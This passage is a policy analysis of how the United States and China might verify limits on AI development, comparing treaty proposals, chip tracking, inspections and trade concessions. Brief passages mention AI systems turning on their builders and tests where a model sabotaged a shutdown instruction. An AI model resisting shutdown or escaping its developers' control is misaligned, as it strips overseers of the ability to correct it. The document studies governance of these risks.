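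A complete register of chips would let inspectors see where displaced chips had gone, but it would not stop China from using them after a breakout. The safest civilian benefit is therefore a finished product, such as a new drug or a better weather forecast, because it contains no computing power that anyone can redirect. Receiving a finished product would still free the chips that China would have used to develop it, but probably not many. Finished products are also the benefit furthest from what Beijing has asked for.

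### Tariffs and minerals

Trade terms avoid almost all of this difficulty. Lower tariffs on Chinese toys and American fish don't help either country train models, and each government can restore its tariffs. Officials from the two countries also negotiate tariffs regularly. In September they recommended more favourable tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction.

The United States and China have traded export controls before, so Washington has already accepted that some technology controls are negotiable. Under the truce of November 2025, China promised to effectively eliminate its controls on rare earths and other critical minerals, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). In return, the United States kept some tariffs suspended and delayed a rule extending its export restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted Chinese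 companies, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*.

The American concessions were due to expire on 10 November 2026, but the governments later extended them by two months. An expiry date is useful in an inspection agreement because the concession ends unless somebody acts to continue it. If a tariff cut lasted three months at a time and each renewal depended on a completed inspection, a government that refused inspectors would lose the tariff cut without its rival having to agree on a punishment.

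Trade concessions have other weaknesses. They benefit exporters and shoppers, while inspections burden AI companies and the armed forces, so Xi or Trump would have to overrule one group for the sake of another. It is also hard to know how much access to expect in return for a tariff cut. If the September arrangement lowered tariffs by ten percentage points (a made-up figure), importers in each country would save $3 billion a year. Toy companies would value that saving, but a general who fears that inspectors will find a military computing site may not care about it.

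Minerals are the most obvious thing China could offer, but they raise a mild version of the restricted-input problem again. Chip makers use gallium and germanium, so a steady supply would help the United States build more of what the agreement limits. The effect would be slow and much smaller than that of supplying finished chips.

The greater risk is that trade disputes would spread to the inspections. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that, in the week of the Shenzhen summit, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the new chip rules while its suspension of a ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports was about to expire. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told the newspaper that Beijing should not reimpose its rare earth controls because that would wreck the truce. If the United States had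 been granting tariff concessions in exchange for inspections, its inspectors could have lost their access in the same dispute.

If trade disputes added a separate 5% risk every three months to the earlier example of accidental refusals, the chance that a 36-month pause would break down would rise from 46% to 71%. Negotiators could reduce the added risk by reserving a few tariff lines for the AI agreement and promising not to change them in other disputes. The promise would be hard to keep, because in a trade war each government looks for whatever hurts the other most.

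### Safety research and visits

Both governments have endorsed some joint work on safety. Xi has proposed working together to prevent the misuse of AI, and Bessent wants to compare methods of testing models. Joint research would make the pause more valuable and more pleasant to negotiate. In Gan's example, if both countries did the research and the follower also doubled its stock of chips, cooperation would end at month 19.5, slightly later than without the research or the extra chips.

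Safety research is a weak concession because a laboratory cannot take back a method for making models safer once it has shared it, and it usually wants its rival to use the method anyway. The United States would gain nothing by threatening to let Chinese models become more dangerous. Sharing safety research therefore adds to what both sides gain from an agreement but gives neither much leverage over the other.

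The subject also matters, because a method for checking whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon includes questions and answers that a weapon-maker would want. Bucknall and colleagues' warning about joint research on verification also applies here.

The United States and China could start more safely by comparing test results on a model that anyone can already download. Each could test it separately, and they could then work out why any results differed. Suppose each side gives the model its own set of 200 tasks and it succeeds on about half. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to ten percentage points in the scores. A government with no practice in such comparisons might take that gap as proof that the other was hiding a dangerous ability. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 revealed a similar disagreement between two methods of measuring a bomb's yield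 before anyone had to use them to judge a violation.

Visits would be a larger step, and would differ from the exchanges announced in September, under which China will invite 100,000 young Americans to study and visit over five years. Visits between the bodies that test models would expose fairly little and would probably not need new laws. Visits to data centres would need either the consent of the companies that own them or a law requiring the companies to allow entry. Congress passed such a law in 1998 so that inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention could enter private American plants. A formal treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

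The two governments could use the incident channel for more than warnings. At present each country decides what counts as an incident, and it has a reason not to report one that embarrasses it. The governments could add a fixed duty, for instance to announce every training run above an agreed size a month before it starts, as in the declaration agreement that Daley considers. Neither side would have to give up any chips, and inspectors could later compare the announcements with what they found. But each government would also learn from the announcements how far ahead or behind it was, and the one behind might decide to speed up.

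## Compare the packages proposed for checking AI limits

Several groups have combined inspections, trades and penalties into packages that the United States and China could adopt. They range from a treaty that could halt the development of stronger AI for decades to regular talks in which neither side promises anything.

The strictest package is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to control it. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents Plan A, a slower, jointly supervised route to superintelligence in 2040. The project's researchers think that people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Choussat and Khoja propose what they call whole-lab inspection,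 in which the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's AI companies.

Other researchers would rely on chips with built-in guarantees, such as the flexHEGs that Aarne and Petrie describe, or on an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA. The 2025 paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that countries should be able to import advanced chips only if such an agency has certified their AI rules.

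The least demanding packages set no limits on AI. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment commentary, recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own AI safer for its own reasons and the two compare notes. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), a Brookings commentary, recommends a similar dialogue between technical experts.

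| Proposal | What it limits | Who inspects whom | What each side gets | Order of steps | Cheating it can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | training above 10^24 FLOP, and research towards superintelligence | the two countries check each other and everyone else | the same restraint from its rival; other members also get AI infrastructure | locate chips, then monitor their use | no figure |
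| Plan A | how capable AI may become | each audits the other's data centres and chip factories | the same access; other members also get models, data centres and a share of the wealth | track chips, audit, advance slowly, pause in 2035, restart in 2040 | about 1.5% of chips hidden, for a decade or so |
| Whole-lab inspection | AI research without close human supervision, and some kinds of training | each places inspectors in the other's companies | the same access | one country slows down and offers inspections, and the other matches it | no figure |
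| Chip guarantees | any rule that the chips can enforce | devices check the chips, and inspectors check the factories | unspecified | build the devices, then agree limits | very little, since one compromised device might be enough |
| AI agency | whatever the agency's standards forbid | the agency checks each member's rules | the right to import advanced chips | certification, then chips | no figure |
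| Parallel safety work or dialogue | nothing jointly | nobody | information | each country acts when it chooses | any amount, because nobody has promised anything |

Plan A is the only package that spells out reciprocity, phasing and payment together. MIRI's draft and whole-lab inspection both rely on reciprocity, and neither specifies a payment between the United States and China. MIRI's draft does offer benefits to other countries, with sanctions for those that stay out. The agency would exchange chips for inspection. Proposals for chip guarantees mostly leave the exchange to diplomats. Sheehan wants no exchange, and neither do MacCarthy and Schonander.

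### How much hidden computing each limit can bear

A limit on training works only if inspectors know where the chips are. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan, the two governments would send auditors to the few factories that make AI chips, trace existing chips through sales records, and move them to data centres that the other side could audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that these steps would account for 98.5% of existing chips.

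Whether 98.5% is enough depends on the limit. If China had two million chips as fast as an H100 and hid 1.5% of them, the 30,000 hidden chips would complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about a day, running at 40% of their top speed as in the earlier examples. They would need more than two and a half years to reach 10^27 FLOP, the loosest threshold among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared.

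Hidden chips are therefore a much bigger problem for MIRI's draft. In a year, those 30,000 chips could complete a training run almost 100 times as large as the one that produced DeepSeek-R1. Scher and colleagues would use intelligence agencies, police, electricity records, whistleblowers and challenge inspections to find them. The chips would draw about 30 megawatts, so China would have to split them among at least four sites to keep each one below the size that the image classifier reliably detected. That would be difficult but possible for a government.

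Plan A can tolerate more cheating because the legal projects keep advancing. There would be about 65 chips in the open for every hidden one, so a secret project would normally fall further behind. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If that is right, the response window for this kind of breakout is about ten times as long as the 12 months in Gan's example. But the estimate comes from the plan's designers and depends on how much a secret project could learn from everybody else.

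A secret project could learn a lot under Plan A, because the plan would also make companies publish how they train their models. Planned Obsolescence's blog post *Total research transparency would be nice* welcomes this as a way to find out which methods are dangerous and stop using them. The secret project would still be short of chips, but it could catch up once the legal projects pause in 2035. Inspectors would therefore most need to find it before the pause begins.

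### A ban without an end date, or a pause with one

MIRI's halt could last for decades, while Plan A's pause has a scheduled end. Astral Codex Ten gives three reasons for a deadline. Arms agreements tend to collapse, as New START and the Iran deal did. A longer pause gives a hidden project more time to succeed. And as chips and methods improve, a dangerous model may eventually need no more equipment than a university department owns, and inspectors could not then find every machine.

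Scher and colleagues accept that better methods would weaken their cap, so they propose banning research that would produce such methods or undermine verification. Astral Codex Ten replies that stopping all such progress might require measures that look authoritarian, or slowing the whole economy. The MIRI researchers concede that their treaty creates some openings for authoritarian rule but think the present race creates more.

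The disagreement is partly about how hard it will be to make superintelligence safe. Plan A's designers hope that AI systems as good as the best human experts could solve the problem during the pause, while people keep them in guarded data centres. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the pause could continue if the problem remained unsolved (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Gan's result on how monitoring gets harder as chips accumulate suggests an extension would be much harder to police than the first few years.

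A permanent ban needs broader and broader checks on research as time passes, while a pause with an end date depends on scientists finishing on schedule. If governments expected the science to take 30 years, Plan A would commit them to renegotiating at the worst moment. If they expected it to take five, MIRI's restrictions on research would be a heavy burden for little extra safety.

### Looking at the research as well as the chips

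Counting chips and computation may not be enough, even when all the chips are at known sites. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that coarse measures, such as the total computation behind a model or the share of chips used for training, reveal too little to stop covert AI development. One training run could produce a model that predicts the weather, and another of the same size could produce one that breaks into computers.

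Whole-lab inspection is strongest here because inspectors who read a company's code and work logs could see what a run was for. Choussat and Khoja suggest limits on post-training, the further training a model gets after its first long run. Inspectors could measure how much post-training had improved the model and block its release if the gain was too large. They could also permit further training in medicine or in resisting misuse, for instance, while forbidding it in other skills.

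They could also look for companies whose AI systems were designing their successors with little human involvement, which Choussat and Khoja consider the most dangerous path. Neither MIRI's cap nor a chip count would catch this work directly, because it may consist of many small experiments. MIRI's researchers would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, but these might miss a small, loyal team.

The weakness of whole-lab inspection is that inspectors can enter only the companies they know about. To find the others, governments would still have to trace chips through a register, much as under Plan A, and the inspections would expose secrets in addition to whatever the register reveals.

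### Whether China would keep the benefits and block enforcement

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, reject any agreement to limit AI. They argue that China accepts the benefits of trade agreements and then uses its power to stop its partners from enforcing the rules. They also argue that courts would make American companies obey an AI treaty, while Communist Party officials would make sure Chinese companies did not.

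The proposals that impose limits already assume that a rival may cheat. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A's scenario was written so that the American government makes only good decisions, but other countries try to thwart it whenever they have a reason to. The proposals are better compared by how much of its gains China could keep after inspectors caught it cheating. Under whole-lab inspection and MIRI's draft, China's main gain would be American restraint, which Washington could end. Under an agency that handed out chips, China would keep all the chips delivered before the violation.

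MIRI's draft has a different weakness. An Executive Council, at first made up only of the United States and China, would govern the treaty. If the council needed both votes to act, either government could block a finding against itself. The draft reduces this danger by supporting each country's own intelligence gathering and verification. Negotiators could also copy the snapback clause in the Iran deal, so that concessions would end unless both governments voted to continue them.

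Dodge and Hochberg cite the Versailles Treaty, under which other governments knew that Germany was cheating and did nothing. This is a fair warning, but more about the will to respond than the ability to detect violations. Coe and Vaynman's account of the Allied supervisors suggests that inspection worked well while it lasted. A treaty would need penalties that take effect without a new political decision.

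The two critics also claim that nobody could inspect AI, since the same model can write a legal brief and help with a cyberattack without any change in a stock of weapons. That is a good argument against trying to verify how people use AI, and Harack and colleagues also expect severe political resistance to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. The critics' argument is weaker against limits on large training runs, which need thousands of specialised chips. The United Nations briefing *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) names computing power as one of the most promising areas for checking what developers are doing.

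Dodge and Hochberg's preferred policy also depends on tracking chips. They want strict export controls that cover cloud services and chips already sold. They admit that present controls leak, and point out that Singapore charged three men in 2025 over a scheme that allegedly hid the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. If Washington could not find such chips, its export controls would fail as well. A treaty would give it more evidence, from Chinese records and visits to Chinese sites, though China might falsify the records. Dodge and Hochberg disclose that the AI system Claude largely wrote the section that discusses verification, and that they edited it.

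### What the leader gives up

Dodge and Hochberg say that China favours AI arms control because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. Plan A's designers partly agree. They expect China to accept partly because it is losing and would be better off with an enforced tie. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among their treaty's drawbacks.

How much the United States would lose by signing depends on how long its lead would last without an agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that American and allied control over the supply of chips and chip-making tools will last for five to ten years. Both could be right, because the first estimate is about AI models and the second is about hardware. A president who expected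 the hardware advantage to widen the lead in models would give up much more by signing.

The main example in Gan's game gives each country half the control of what comes after a race. Suppose instead that both expect the United States to get 60% after a race but only half after a pause. The monitoring floor then rises to 0.0368 findings a month. At that floor, the agreement leaves the United States 0.27 better off than racing and China 0.75 better off. A payment of 0.24 from China to the United States would equalize their gains.

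If the side that gains more from a pause should compensate the other, and that side is China, then China should be offering something, perhaps minerals or trade terms. None of the packages includes such a payment. Most benefit-sharing schemes would instead have the leader pay the follower.

The model also shows that payment stops helping if both countries expect the United States to get more than two-thirds of the control after a race. China would then prefer waiting to racing even after catching the United States cheating, so its threat to restart the race would not be believable, and money would not fix that. At about the same point, the United States would no longer gain enough from a pause to pay for the monitoring it needs.

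Kokotajlo argues that a lead in AI is dangerous to the country that has it. He told Rodriguez and Cox that a state is very unlikely to lose control of its own nuclear weapons, but that under present conditions he thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on the people who built them. He also fears that a president or a company could use superintelligence to end American democracy. If American leaders agreed, a race would be worth less to them, so they would give up less by pausing. Dodge and Hochberg draw the opposite conclusion from some of the same evidence, including tests in which a model sabotaged an instruction to shut down. They want the United States to go as fast as possible because they expect its adversaries to build such systems whatever it does.

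### Stopping a failed agreement from speeding up the race

A pause that collapses could leave both countries better equipped to race than they were before it. Kokotajlo expects computing power to grow tenfold or even a hundredfold while an agreement lasts. One of Plan A's four principles is therefore reversibility, meaning new data centres would not survive the end of the deal. The scenario places Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where the other side could reach them.

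Friedman criticises both parts of this idea in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that Canada and Mongolia have their own interests and are not just convenient locations, and that vulnerable data centres could make a crisis worse. Submarines carrying nuclear missiles can survive a first attack, so their owner can wait, but a government that expects to lose its data centres may use them, seize the other side's or attack first. A false alarm could have the same effect.

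Friedman's objection is strong because the sums are large. At the price Scher and colleagues give, about $500,000 for 16 H100s, a data centre with 100,000 of them would contain roughly $3 billion of chips. In the earlier example, where any refusal automatically ended the pause, there was a 46% chance that a refusal for innocent reasons would end it within 36 months. A government would be reckless to tie the destruction of its rival's data centres to such a trigger. It would be safer to let either side switch the chips off for a month and reserve destruction for an open withdrawal, though switching them off would require secure devices that do not yet exist.

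The hostage data centres would, however, stop the response window from shrinking as chips accumulated, without requiring both countries to give up commercial computing. A freeze on new chips would also stop the window from shrinking, with less risk of a crisis but more lost growth.

Whole-lab inspection and MIRI's draft rely on threats outside the agreement. Choussat and Khoja suggest that if either country refused or withdrew access, the other could restrict exports, sabotage suppliers or corrupt training runs through cyberattacks. MIRI's draft provides for sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disrupting attempts to build superintelligence. Such threats might deter violations, but they also give a host a reason to keep inspectors away from its suppliers, networks and data centre layouts, because what they learn there would help in an attack. Coe and Vaynman describe this conflict between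 inspection and security.

### Whether companies would go along

Companies would have to admit the inspectors, move the chips and pay some of the costs. MIRI's draft would affect the most chip owners because it forbids keeping more than 16 H100s' worth of chips outside a monitored site. Many universities and ordinary businesses could exceed that limit by spending half a million dollars. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the cost to industry and financial markets, though their treaty would let people keep using today's AI.

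Plan A is easier on companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would keep training and selling models, but in monitored data centres and below a shared ceiling. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the plan's supporters are "not exactly de-growthers". He estimates that verification equipment would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion site. In Gan's example, monitoring at the floor costs each country more than half of what it gains from the pause. If Kokotajlo is right, expense would not prevent a deal, and the main obstacle would be secrecy.

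Companies would lose much more from having to publish their training methods, which are among the main things that set them apart. Plan A imposes this loss deliberately, to help other companies and countries catch up. The leading company would therefore have the strongest reason to lobby against the plan, and the most money to do it with.

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. Choussat and Khoja report that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message. But developing tools is a much smaller commitment than admitting Chinese inspectors, which neither company promised to do.

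A government could also force the companies to comply, or take them over. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that a government frightened enough to make this deal would be unlikely to leave superintelligence in private hands. Public ownership would make it easier to order companies to admit inspectors, but it would also turn commercial laboratories into state facilities, which governments usually guard more closely. Vaynman and Volpe found that agreements are rare where civilian and military uses are hard to separate, which suggests that nationalising the companies could make a deal harder.

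### Certificates in exchange for chips

An international AI agency would spread the work of inspection and spare a host from admitting its rival's officials. It could also help smaller countries get advanced chips, which few of them can make. A country would adopt rules for its own companies, the agency would certify them, and exporters could then sell it the chips.

Dodge and Hochberg cite the precedent of Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful purposes through what became the IAEA. Some of the technology shared and people trained under such arrangements later ended up in weapons programmes. AI chips would be at least as easy to divert because they need no conversion, though an exporter could watch how a country used one year's chips before shipping the next year's.

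The exchange suits China less well, because its companies have shown little interest in the chips already on offer and the threat of losing imports would be fairly weak. Certification also couldn't settle whether the agency would be allowed to enter an American or Chinese military site, and its inspectors, like the IAEA's in Iran, would depend on the host's cooperation. An AI agency would probably work best as an addition to an agreement between the United States and China, covering countries outside their rivalry.

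### Talking without a bargain

Sheehan thinks that binding agreements with real force are probably not possible now. He argues that each country should reduce the risks from its own AI, whatever the other does, because that serves its own security. The two would share some methods for detecting dangerous abilities, and each would learn how seriously the other takes a risk. He would treat a binding agreement as a bonus.

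This approach requires no minimum level of monitoring, because neither country makes concessions that rely on the other's promises. Chinese regulators already require companies to register and test many models, and Sheehan argues that Americans could learn from these procedures without copying the censorship. His rule of thumb for sharing research is that a method that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary.

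Sheehan agrees with MacCarthy and Schonander that the talks should not trade safety measures for chips. Sheehan argues that a country which made its AI safer only as a concession would do it half-heartedly. This argument is persuasive for research and testing, where inspectors can't measure effort, but less so for a limit on training, because a run below 10^24 FLOP meets the limit whatever the motive.

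MacCarthy and Schonander also describe two more ambitious versions. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would probably constrain China's AI and modestly constrain America's. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, has suggested a crisis mechanism with red lines on issues such as cyberattacks, biological threats and stolen models. MacCarthy and Schonander think both are too ambitious for the next round of talks. McGuire's version is also difficult because it would require more of China than of the United States, and he wants to keep export controls out of the talks, though easing them is the concession Beijing most wants.

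Keeping AI talks separate from trade talks may already be harder than either commentary supposed in July. Officials held their first AI dialogue since the Beijing summit during a round of trade consultations, and Treasury Secretary Bessent has handled both subjects. This overlap doesn't prove that anyone traded concessions on one for concessions on the other.

The larger problem is that some precautions benefit a country only if its rival takes them too. In Gan's example, each country does better by advancing regardless of what its rival does, so well-informed leaders acting in their own interests would still race. Talks might change these incentives by persuading both sides that a race is more dangerous than they thought, but they could not show either side that the other had stopped racing. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough and that governments would then have to adapt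 quickly. Verification takes time to prepare, so they would need to develop it during the modest talks.

### What each proposal could try first

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He expects this to slow China too, because Chinese developers learn so much from American ones. One rule he suggests would reserve 80% of a company's computing power for customers and leave 20% for research. A trial of this rule at one company would show whether auditors can tell customer use from research when the company's own researchers are among the heaviest users of its models.

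MIRI's draft and Plan A both depend on finding hidden chips, and each government could test this at home by having one agency hide groups of chips around the country and another search for them. If the searchers found all 30 of 30 groups, the organisers could be 95% confident that the true miss rate was below about 10%. To show with the same confidence that it was below 1.5%, the figure on which Plan A relies, the searchers would have to find about 200 groups without missing one. A small trial could therefore show that the method works fairly well, but could not confirm Plan A's figure. The hiders would also need to behave like a determined government, with false sales records and guarded sites.

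Plan A also needs an audited data centre. The contributor at Astral Codex Ten expects the equipment to take one to two years to prepare, and has recommended grants to organisations that are building it. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot that the engineering firm is building on a single rack of Nvidia H200s. The pilot taps the network and re-runs the work to check that it matches what the operator declared. This is the firm's own account, and success in a friendly laboratory would be weak evidence that the system could withstand a rival's attempts to cheat. A more informative trial would invite Chinese engineers to try to fool it and American engineers to try to fool a Chinese device.

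Trials of chip guarantees could follow the same pattern. Each country's experts would receive 20 identical devices, spend a few months trying to break them, and report the weaknesses to both governments. A security service that found a serious flaw would be tempted to keep it secret. The organisers could discourage this by planting several flaws and checking whether each team reported them.

A government could first test whole-lab inspection at a single company, using auditors from its own country or a friendly one. The organisers would plant a mock forbidden project to see whether the auditors found it. They would also plant a harmless trade secret and later ask the auditors what they had learned. The trial would measure how likely the inspection is to detect a forbidden project and how intrusive it is, neither of which Choussat and Khoja quantify. Chinese and American inspectors could then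 run a version at two companies that do no military work.

An AI agency could start with a country that has a few data centres, wants more chips and does not threaten anyone. Its inspectors would certify the country's rules, visit the data centres and compare what they found with the national regulator's reports. This would test the procedures, but not whether a great power would comply.

Dialogue requires only the right participants. MacCarthy and Schonander report that at a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. They recommend that both delegations pair senior officials with specialists who test models. A month before the next session, the two governments could exchange lists of participants and one technical question, such as how each tests whether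 a model can help someone make a pathogen.
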